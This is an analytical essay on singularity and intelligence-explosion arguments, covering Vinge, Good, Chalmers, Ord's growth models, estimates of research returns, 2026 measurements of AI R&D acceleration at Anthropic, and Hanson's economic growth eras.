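In his replies, Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that progress would then become "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also regretted that "singularity" suggests something going infinite. He had meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. This is a weaker claim than his earlier image of an opaque wall, because a future that needs a more complicated description can still be described.

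Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many smart people from thinking past a certain point, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who discouraged such thinking. Vinge answered that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans himself. He added that if the transition were slow, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death", which assumes that some of it can be right.

### Does the horizon recede?

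Vinge ties the limit of prediction to an event, so it should come nearer every year, unlike the horizon at sea, which stays the same distance ahead of a ship. His 2010 notes fit this reading. Asked whether people knew more than before about the world after the singularity, he answered no, since "the intelligence of the top players afterwards would be beyond us". He thought the period leading up to it might have become clearer.

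The horizon could still recede in two ways. First, the expected date of the singularity could keep slipping, which was Platt's complaint about AI forecasts. If it were always thirty years away, the horizon would in practice keep receding. Second, people could enhance their own intelligence. Vinge reports that many enthusiasts for intelligence amplification expect that people who grow smarter along the way might find the singularity as navigable as past technological revolutions. For them the horizon would recede, but unenhanced people would still reach it. A claim that the future is unpredictable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is predicting and from what date.

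### Unpredictability and speed

After the replies were published, Hanson wrote in *Singularity* (1998) that Vinge had mostly resolved his concerns about unknowability, and that the central issue was now timing. Hanson thought most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, but Vinge thought this would probably happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

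Hanson took Vinge's evolutionary analogy to mean that faster processors bring faster progress, and raised two objections. First, progress accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although human brains got no faster. Second, computers then became enormously faster with little effect on the rate of progress. Both objections count against a simple link between processor speed and economic growth. The second is weaker against Vinge's scenario because the machines in it do the research themselves, which the computers of 1998 did not.

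How fast a change happens is separate from whether anyone can foresee it. A bacterial culture that doubles every twenty minutes grows a thousandfold in under three and a half hours, and a student can plot that growth in advance. The Cambrian explosion, the appearance of many complex new life forms about half a billion years ago, took millions of years, but no one could have predicted it by studying earlier life. By 2010 Vinge thought the Cambrian explosion might be a better precedent for the singularity than the rise of humankind.

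Vinge expected a very fast transition but allowed for a slow one. In a hard takeoff the change might take less than a hundred hours, and in a soft one it could take decades or more than a century. Both end with superhuman agents, so his reason for expecting unpredictability applies equally to both. But during a soft takeoff people could keep revising their forecasts, each of which would need to reach only a few months ahead, while a hard takeoff would leave no time to revise them.

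## Good's ultraintelligent machine: machines that improve machines

Whether a takeoff would be hard or soft depends on how much each generation of machines can improve the next, and how quickly. I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, made the original case for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument fills only a few sentences:

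1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument is sound as far as step 3. If people built the machine, it was the best they could do, and a better designer could improve on it. But step 4 requires more. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good implicitly assumes the process can repeat, with each machine building its successor, which Ord and others call recursive self-improvement. The gains must also not dwindle. Suppose the second machine is 10 percent better than the first, the third is 5 percent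 better than the second, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine improves on the last, but none is ever more than 22 percent better than the first.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the missing steps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a system of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, that AI will lead to AI+ soon after, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build the next system. "Before long" may mean centuries and "soon after" may mean decades, so his conclusion allows a much slower process than the word "explosion" suggests.

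Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ requires an extendible method, one that people can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction creates intelligence but is not extendible, and copying a brain might not be either. So the argument does not require a brain-like design, which could even be a handicap. His step from AI+ to AI++ relies on the proportionality thesis that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 percent better than the last, the 25th successor is more than ten times as good as the first machine. This thesis rules out the dwindling series, but it is an empirical claim that Chalmers had no measurements to support.

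### From an argument to an equation

Recent models replace the proportionality thesis with an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 for technology in general:

$dA/dt = c\,A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$

Here A is the quality of AI software, usually its efficiency, or how much work it does with a given amount of computing. E is research effort and c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, $cE^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. Doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$, while each doubling of A divides it by $2^{\beta}$, because the easier ideas are gone. Growth therefore slows as A rises unless research effort increases enough to compensate.

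If AI does all the research, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many AI researchers whenever the software becomes twice as efficient. Effort is then proportional to A, say E = kA, and the equation becomes

$dA/dt = c k^{\lambda} A^{1+\varepsilon}$, with $\varepsilon = \lambda - \beta$

This is the knowledge equation again, with φ = 1 + ε. Growth accelerates if λ exceeds β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. (Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 in the same cases.) When research effort grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows r times as fast, so r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Under full automation, one doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which then produces r further doublings.

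The date of the infinity follows from the growth rate, g = (dA/dt)/A, which equals $ck^{\lambda}A^{\varepsilon}$. As A grows at the rate g, g itself grows at the rate εg, so

$dg/dt = \varepsilon g^2$, and therefore $1/g = 1/g_0 - \varepsilon t$

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. If ε is positive, the right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at

$T = 1/(\varepsilon g_0)$

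At that moment g, and A with it, becomes infinite.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and software efficiency starts out doubling once a year, so that g₀ is 0.69. The blow-up time is then 1/(0.2 × 0.69), or about 7.2 years. The first doubling takes a little over eleven months, and each later one takes 87 percent as long as the one before. Halfway to the blow-up, the growth rate has only doubled. A has grown 32-fold by then, compared with 12-fold if the growth rate had stayed constant.

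If r is a little below 1, the same algebra implies that the speed-up fades. Let β be 1 and λ be 0.8, so that r is 0.8 and ε is −0.2. A company that automated its research could probably run far more AI researchers than it ever had human ones. If research effort jumped tenfold, the growth rate would jump by a factor of 10^0.8, or 6.3, and then fall back to its old level over about six years. In that time, software efficiency would grow 10,000-fold, compared with about 67-fold without the jump. Growth keeps accelerating only if r is above 1, but a speed-up that fades could still be enormous.

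### Software, chip design and chip production

In the loop just described, AI improves software while the chips stay the same. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, adds a loop in which AI improves chip technology and another in which it improves chip production. The software loop alone could drive a software intelligence explosion. Adding the chip technology loop would produce an "AI-technology" explosion, and all three loops together would produce a "full-stack" explosion.

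The loops run at very different speeds. According to Ord, redesigning a scaffold (the program around a model that gives it tools and instructions) can take seconds, improving the initial training of a model takes months, and replacing the light-based machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out a simple version of the chip loop in 1985. Suppose the researchers are AIs running on the chips they design, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The second then takes one year, the third takes six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. His model leaves out the growing difficulty of chip design and the time it takes to build a factory.

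A software explosion would not need new factories or, at first, faster economic growth. Machine ability could rise steeply inside one company's data centres while national output grew at its usual rate. A faster loop in chip production, however, requires buildings, equipment and electricity, which statisticians count.

### How large is r?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has been improving with how fast the number of human researchers in the field has grown. Software has probably improved faster, which means r is above 1 in the model. If so, the first systems that can fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, on the same computers.

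AI research depends on experiments, and the computing power for them has grown along with the number of researchers. If some past progress came from bigger experiments, an estimate of r that credits all of it to researchers will be too high for a world in which the number of chips is fixed.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues puts λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. If efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, the blow-up comes in under 17 months. But one estimate cited in the working paper has a 90 percent interval for r from 0.73 to 2.09, which includes values too low for a blow-up. An illustrative probability curve that Li and colleagues fitted to that interval gives a 74 percent chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is about 17 months, but there is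 a 15 percent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten. The average wait in that case is infinite, because the blow-up is extremely far off when r is barely above 1.

The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the workforce more than doubles its output. In Jones's model, as Ord describes it, λ is at most 1, since researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion. That comparison is a little unfair, because fixing λ at 1 would also mean estimating β again from the same data. If the new estimate kept r at 1.39, the blow-up would come after about 23 months instead of 17. One defence of a high λ is that AI researchers may become cleverer as well as more numerous. Ord notes that models built on efficiency leave this out, which makes them something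 of a lower bound.

In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found that the AI researchers they interviewed accepted that recursive improvement is possible but disagreed about when it might happen and how to govern it.

### What the infinity means

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects A to become infinite. Like Sandberg, he thinks the model must have failed by the date when A would become infinite. Researchers claim only that accelerating growth could fit a large part of the rise better than exponential growth.

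He also argues that the infinity is harder to reach, even in theory, than the equation suggests. In a differential equation, every improvement feeds back instantly, but a new AI system must be designed, trained and deployed before it can contribute to research. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. If ability A grows according to dA/dt = A² and starts at 1, it reaches infinity at t = 1. If instead each generation takes one unit of time and adds the square of the current ability, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. This growth is far faster than exponential, but A remains finite at all times.

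A can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the loop runs infinitely many times before then. This is possible if generation times keep halving, as in Solomonoff's model, but not if they run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because their sum grows without limit. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one. The gains can even shrink, if they do so slowly enough. Li and colleagues get a matching result from a different model, in which any fixed delay before improvements reach the research workforce keeps A finite at every date, however large r is. Growth is still extremely fast: with their values and a three-month delay, the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months.

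Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. He finds it more plausible that growth would speed up from a human-paced exponential to a much faster machine-paced one, continue at that rate for a while and then level off near some ceiling. This would fit most people's idea of an intelligence explosion without growth ever becoming infinite. Even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would produce a decade's progress each year.

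His analysis also makes r a less reliable test for an explosion. If a quantity's growth rate rose from 10 percent a month to 20 and then 30, many economists' models would imply that the quantity would become infinite in a finite time, but it would stay finite forever if the pattern continued. A value of r above 1 for a time is evidence for an explosion but not proof, because the outcome depends on how r changes later and how far the generation time can fall.

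### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad argues that the intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence and has not had it. That was hard to dispute in 2010, when Chalmers wrote. Proponents can now point to estimates of r and to measured acceleration inside one laboratory, but neither shows growth close to the several orders of magnitude that Thorstad has in mind.

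He also objects that good ideas become harder to find. Keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, according to a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Proponents reply that β already represents this difficulty. The same figures support their case. Research effort doubled about four times over the period, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than twenty times, so r for chips was about 5. Ideas can therefore become much harder to find and still come fast enough for acceleration. But the figure for chips reflects decades in which factories grew too, and it is weak evidence about software.

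Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the model. If a tenth of the work of AI research cannot be sped up, the research as a whole can go at most ten times faster. Training runs are an obvious candidate for such a bottleneck. Ord describes a reply by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who considered AI systems that speed up the training of their successors, so that the bottleneck shrinks with each generation. Ord expects this to stop at some minimum training time, and he says Eth and Davidson do too. Bottlenecks therefore limit how far growth can accelerate, but they do not prevent a large speed-up before that limit is reached.

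Thorstad's fourth objection is that physical limits will stop the growth, because transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms and chips need energy and money. Ord accepts that growth has limits, including those of silicon and the lack of training data on many subjects, and adds that an explosion could stall well below the limits of intelligence itself. Nobody knows how far above the human range the lowest limit lies, and proponents who assume there is ample room have the burden of showing it.

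The last objection is that ability grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only a linear rise in Elo ratings. Ord replies that a rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent, so the same programs have also improved exponentially. A quantity that reaches infinity at a finite date on one of these scales also reaches it on the other. The objection therefore fails as an argument against infinite growth in the mathematical model, but Ord's reply does not refute Thorstad's practical point. If a thousand times more computing produces only a modest gain in what a machine can do, we can infer little about intelligence from a steep rise in efficiency.

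### Evidence from 2026: time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on November 20, 2026, METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and by the time of the report the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

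A feedback loop with r above 1 would make doubling times keep shrinking, so a constant doubling time, however short, is not evidence of such a loop. The doubling time has shrunk from METR's first estimate of about seven months, made in 2025. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that several measures of AI ability accelerated at about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. Developers train these models by rewarding correct answers, which works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check. A new training method that people invented could therefore explain the acceleration without any loop, and progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

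The measurements are also rough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an estimate for a single model that ranges from 5 to 66 hours, which covers more than a year of progress at the present pace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues that work inside companies is messier than benchmark tasks, and that AI can reliably finish only much shorter tasks there. He reports that the length of tasks AI could finish at OpenAI with 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But he used little or no data from Anthropic, where the evidence for a speed-up is strongest.

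Time horizons are also hard to interpret. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used them to predict when AI would replace human programmers, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it is unclear what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. Ord makes the opposite point, that a time horizon resembles the average time between failures and so could become infinite when a system stops making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test. Only the measure would be infinite, and the machine might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. Time horizons show that machine ability is growing quickly, but they don't explain why it is growing.

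### Evidence from 2026: one laboratory's research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at the loop more directly. Over eleven weeks, METR staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

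The main measurement, a score that combines many benchmarks, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could still fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

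A speed-up counts as a loop only if AI caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It also set aside hiring, new data and a research breakthrough because, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, any of these might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it has lasted. METR guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration was due to AI. Outsiders cannot check this figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details could show competitors how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

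Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If research effort really rose 12-fold and progress only doubled, the equation would put λ between 0.2 and 0.3, far below the 1.40 in Chan and colleagues' paper, and r would probably be well below 1. The comparison is crude, since the 12-fold figure describes the latest model and the benchmark trend covers a year. More likely, people overestimate their own gains, or much of AI research depends on things other than labour, such as computing power. METR, however, saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them.

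Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project used it to revise its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. They all now expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 percent. They could not confidently explain why the model had been wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about its new results too.

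Their forecast is weaker evidence for a loop than it may appear. One of their methods assumes that progress continues at its recent rate, with no further acceleration from automation, and it still gives 2027, so the date could be right even if r were below 1. The 1.7 also comes from METR's report, so the two publications are not independent evidence.

Together they are good evidence that AI now contributes to its own improvement at one company, but they do not show that each improvement speeds up the next enough for progress to keep accelerating. A single rise in the rate of progress could be the start of an explosion or a speed-up that will fade. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the rate again as AI does a growing share of the work. The process also still depends on people, who direct the research, and METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to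 training on its own.

### How early could anyone tell?

Li and colleagues calculated how soon an ideal observer could distinguish acceleration from steady growth. In their model, improvements arrive one at a time at random intervals. The average interval stays the same under steady growth, while under acceleration each improvement shortens it by a fixed proportion. The observer sees every improvement, knows the starting rate and the size of the possible acceleration, and decides once, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. The table uses ε = 0.39 and a starting growth rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

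| Each improvement multiplies ability by | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left before the blow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

An observer gets an early warning when there are many small improvements, but hardly any warning when there are only a few large ones. If each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by a small amount ℓ, the observer needs about $3.2\,\ell^{-2/3}$ improvements to tell the two hypotheses apart. The gap between the hypotheses widens with every improvement, so the evidence grows roughly as ℓ² times the cube of the number observed.

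Real observers are in a much worse position. Someone who did not know the starting rate would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. Real observers also can't see each improvement as it happens. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but this figure measures activity and doesn't give a value for research effort or r.

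Even an observer who knew every parameter could not predict the exact date, because the uncertainty in the remaining time stays proportional to its length until the end. Li and colleagues calculate that if each improvement doubles ability, a response that takes twelve months must begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95 percent chance of being ready in time. Their example starts with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already too late for that chance.

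## Hanson's growth eras: singularity as economic revolution

Robin Hanson defines a singularity by economic growth, which need not speed up when an intelligence explosion begins. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he divides history into long eras in which the economy doubled at a roughly steady pace, and he calls the jumps in growth rate between them singularities. The farming revolution was one, the Industrial Revolution was another, and he thinks a third may be coming. A singularity in this sense doesn't require infinite growth or superhuman intelligence, since the first two involved neither.

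### Two jumps in two million years

Nobody recorded economic output in the Stone Age, so Hanson uses population for the early eras, because by Malthus's argument it would have kept pace with output. By his figures, there were about 10,000 protohumans two million years ago and about 4 million modern humans ten thousand years ago. That is almost nine doublings, or about one every quarter of a million years. The farming population then doubled about every 900 years. In the industrial era, world output has doubled about every 15 years.

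Each switch between eras took less time than the economy had needed to double once in the era before. The economy had been doubling every 250,000 years before farming, which took over within a few millennia, and every 900 years before industry, which took over within a few centuries. In an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Hanson inferred that the next switch would take less than fifteen years.

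Most famous inventions, including fire, writing, computers and plastics, arrived in the middle of an era and barely changed its growth rate. Hanson explains this by diminishing returns. When a product depends on many parts, repeatedly improving one of them adds less and less to the whole, and the world economy has more parts than anything else people have made. He suspects that a new era becomes possible only when the old one reaches a certain scale. Farming may have needed a dense enough population of foragers, and industry may have needed enough farmers.

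### A week, a month or three months

The growth rate rose about 250-fold at the first switch and 60-fold at the second. If the next switch resembles them, today's doubling time of 15 years should fall by a similar factor, to between about three weeks and three months. The article, however, gives "a week to a month". The economist Arnold Kling quoted the same words when the article came out (Kling 2008), so the discrepancy was not introduced later in the online copy.

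The gap probably comes from an earlier and longer paper. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted equations to 54 estimates of world output, most of them by the economic historian Bradford DeLong. To join one era to the next, he combined the two with the formula

$C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$

Here x is the contribution of the old economy and y that of the new one. Each grows exponentially, and a controls how abruptly the faster one takes over. If a is 1, the two add up. A larger a makes the switch more abrupt, and an a near zero makes it more gradual. The best fit has a = 2.4 for farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and a = 0.094 for industry, which helped farming as much as it displaced it. With such a low value, the industrial switch would still be under way, and the doubling time would continue to fall from 15 years to 6.3 years.

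| Era | Doubling time in the 2008 article | Doubling time in the 2000 fit | Doublings by 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foragers | 250,000 years | 224,000 years | 9 |
| Farmers | 900 years | 909 years | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 10 |

Dividing 6.3 years by 250 and by 60 gives 9 and 38 days, close to "a week to a month", but this mixes the two columns. If industry's real doubling time is 6.3 years, the jump from farming was 144-fold, not 60-fold. Used consistently, the 2000 fit gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, a 2004 essay by Hanson that Hal Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, gives 7 to 16 days.

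The article's date for the next switch also suggests that Hanson took his description of the past from one calculation and his forecasts partly from another. Animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, and Hanson writes that if industry lasts for as many doublings, the switch should come by around 2075. In 2008 that left six doublings, which at 15 years each would take until 2098. The 2000 fit, in which doubling times shorten, gives 2072.

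The forecast also depends on the choice of equation. In the same paper Hanson tried a plain sum of four exponentials, which fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7. It needs an extra term between farming and industry that doubles every 58 years, so its recent jumps are much smaller, about 15-fold and then 4-fold. If these jumps are included as precedents, the next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a similarly wide range of one month to four years. In the abstract of the paper's December 2000 version, Hanson wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a new era with a doubling time measured in days.

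The preferred fit has since predicted growth poorly. It implied that world output would be growing at about 5.7 percent a year in 2020 and speeding up towards 11.6 percent. A passage quoted in *Hyperbolic growth* gives the actual rate as around 3.5 percent, down from about 6 percent in 1965. At 3.5 percent the economy doubles every 20 years, so if the next era shortened the doubling time by a factor of 60 to 250, the economy would double every one to four months. That would still be an extraordinary change, but the case for a doubling time of a week has lost its main support.

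Hanson's 2004 essay gives an example of a switch as gradual as the industrial one. Growth is 6 percent in 2040 and stays within ordinary fluctuations of that rate in 2041. It then reaches 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044, 150 percent in 2045 and 500 percent in 2046. Over those five years the economy would grow about 28-fold.

### Why cheap labour would change the growth rate

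Past growth rates don't explain what could make output double in a month, so Hanson looks for a cause in what people spend money on. In rich countries, farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each account for a small part of the economy. If something that takes 5 percent of spending became free, people could buy about 5 percent more of everything else, a one-time gain. He argues that even radical nanotechnology would mainly make cheaper the capital used in manufacturing, which made up less than 10 percent of American output.

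Labour is different because wages take about two thirds of all income in rich countries, and much of the remaining third pays for labour indirectly. A cheap substitute would therefore have a very large effect. It could change the growth rate as well as the level of output, because a factory can make machine workers as fast as the economy needs them, while the human workforce grows slowly.

Machines have been replacing people for centuries without setting off explosive economic growth, and Hanson explains why by comparing tasks to a landscape partly covered by sea. The more people outperform machines at a task, the higher it sits. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on high ground. The sea covers the tasks that machines do better, and it rises as machines become cheaper or more capable.

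Improvements in machines affect workers in two ways. Machines take over some tasks, which hurts the people who did them. But most tasks complement one another, so when machines do some tasks better, the tasks left to people become more valuable. When factories began to mass-produce cars in the 1920s, the pay of saddle makers and stable hands fell, while that of machinists and car designers rose. So far, the gains to workers have usually been larger than the losses. That could change if machines reached a point where a small further improvement let them take over a vast number of tasks at once.

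Hanson gives three reasons growth would then speed up. First, people can build a machine worker much faster than they can raise and educate a human one, which by itself could double or quadruple growth rates. Second, the cost of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, and once most workers are computers, the cost of a worker falls at that rate. Third, a faster-growing economy uses and develops more computers, so computers improve faster still.

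The second reason matters most in the model where he worked the numbers out. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, assumes steady growth, diminishing returns and technology that improves at fixed rates. The growth rate of output is then

$g = \dfrac{g_A + \alpha n + \gamma p}{1 - \beta - \gamma}$

where g_A is the growth rate of general technology, n is that of the human population and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights α, β and γ measure how much output depends on human labour, on other capital and on computers.

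Hanson assumes that general technology grows by 1 percent a year and population by 1.5 percent, and that computer prices halve every two years, which makes their rate of decline, p, about 0.35. He gives labour a weight of α = 0.25 in production, ordinary capital β = 0.5 and computers γ = 0.02. Output then grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years. Once computers can do the human jobs, labour's weight passes to them, so α falls to zero and γ rises to 0.27. Output then grows by 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months. If people still insist on human service in some jobs, so that α falls only to 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

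If computers can do every job but their prices have stopped falling, p is zero and the same formula gives growth of only 4.3 percent, compared with 2.9 percent for human workers under the same condition. So nearly all of the jump comes from the assumption that the cost of a worker keeps halving every two years, rather than from machines being able to do the work.

The model also gives a tenfold jump, not one of 60 to 250 times. Hanson deliberately chose cautious values, and the effect is much larger when he lets technology improve with experience. In that version, moving less than one percentage point of weight from human labour to computers cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving one full point makes growth accelerate without end. A result this sensitive to small changes in the weights is poor support for any particular number, and Hanson went back to the cautious version.

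His reading of past switches also suggests a smaller jump. In the 2000 paper he suggests that each new era begins with a small sector that is already growing fast, and that the whole economy later matches its rate. For example, the number of scientific journals was doubling about every 15 years from 1750, when world output took around a century to double. His candidate for the next such sector is computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years. If the economy came to match that rate, it would double every year or two, much as in his growth model. A doubling time of weeks would require a sector growing far faster than hardware did.

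Fast growth could leave workers poorer. In Hanson's model, wages rise with output as long as humans do the jobs. Once machines can do the same jobs, wages fall with computer prices, possibly below what a person needs to live on. People who own shares or land could become very rich, but Hanson warns in his 2004 essay that those who have only their labour to sell could starve.

### Hanson's earlier doubts

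Hanson had been more sceptical in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), where he argued that a single new technology was unlikely to bring very fast growth. Investors race to start a project as soon as it looks barely worthwhile, so growth speeds up a lot only if a technology raises the return on the worst project anyone still undertakes. To do that, it would have to improve nearly every form of capital, because the inputs it didn't improve would become bottlenecks. For example, even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, the economy would gain little at first, because most of the price of electricity pays for delivery. He thought all new technologies together might bring fast growth in about a century and a half.

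When Finney reposted the 2004 essay, he asked how Hanson would reconcile it with this argument. The best answer is probably that labour, unlike electricity, goes into nearly everything, so a cheap substitute for it comes closer to meeting the 1998 condition than any earlier invention. It still doesn't fully meet the condition, because Hanson's list of possible bottlenecks also included land, raw materials and regulatory approval, which more workers do not directly supply.

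### The forecast without copied brains

Hanson writes that his forecast "does not depend on the rate at which we achieve machine intelligence capabilities", or on how quickly machines become more intelligent. It requires only that machines can do most important mental tasks about as well as people. This separates his claim from Good's. An economic singularity could still occur if returns to research effort were far below 1 and machine intelligence never rose above the human level, provided the machines were cheap and easy to copy.

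His guess about how people will get such machines is a separate claim. He notes that some people hope for a new Einstein with a general theory of intelligence, and some expect an intelligence explosion. Others believe human-level AI will follow soon after computers match the brain's processing power. Still others think the real shortage is knowledge, which the Cyc project had spent 23 years entering into a database, mostly by hand. Hanson found these scenarios interesting but unlikely to happen soon. In 2004 he had written that software able to do almost everything people do could be centuries away at past rates of progress.

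He bet on whole brain emulation instead. Engineers would scan one person's brain in enough detail to locate each part of each neuron, model how each kind of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the result on a computer. Nobody would need to understand how the mind works. He expected good enough scanners and computers within a few decades and thought the models of neuron parts might take longer. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the next copy millions, and the millionth copy a few thousand or less.

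Kling objected that a brain depends on its body's experience. He could not see how an emulator that had never lived in his body could direct it to catch a baseball. Readers replied that a copy of his brain would include whatever the original had learned in that body, which seems right if the copy is accurate enough. The dispute concerns only one route to machines that can do human work, so the argument about labour's share of income would be unaffected if emulation turned out to be impossible.

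Most of the growth claim would still hold if AI reached the same abilities without copying brains, because the three reasons for faster growth apply to any worker that runs on a computer. Hanson's growth paper covers both artificial intelligence and emulations. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* makes a similar forecast without any copied brains. In that forecast, AI automates mental work first and physical work later, and the amount of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks.

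The claim that the switch would be sudden is harder to defend if the AI is not an emulation. Hanson expected a sudden switch because an emulation would have roughly human abilities at nearly every task, so a small fall in its price would make it competitive at all of them. An AI with another design may be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. It would then take over tasks gradually, and those still left to people would hold back the rest.

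Hanson's growth paper includes a case of this kind. He ranks jobs by how large an advantage people have over machines in them, and supposes that the advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile as at the 25th. Machines could then go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years. But the calculation assumes that output per person is already growing by 22 percent a year, so it describes automation in the middle of a boom and does not show how the boom begins.

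### Two precedents and poor early data

Two switches are very few to generalise from. In a LessWrong comment (*All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*), Holtz suspected that people call them "phase shifts" to convince themselves that a simple law explains them. The researcher Ege Erdil replied that nobody can assume present growth will continue for ever either, and that any forecast of future switges needs some model. This is a fair defence of using the record at all, but it does not make two jumps informative about the size of a third, especially when the estimate for one of them is 60-fold or 144-fold, depending on the equation.

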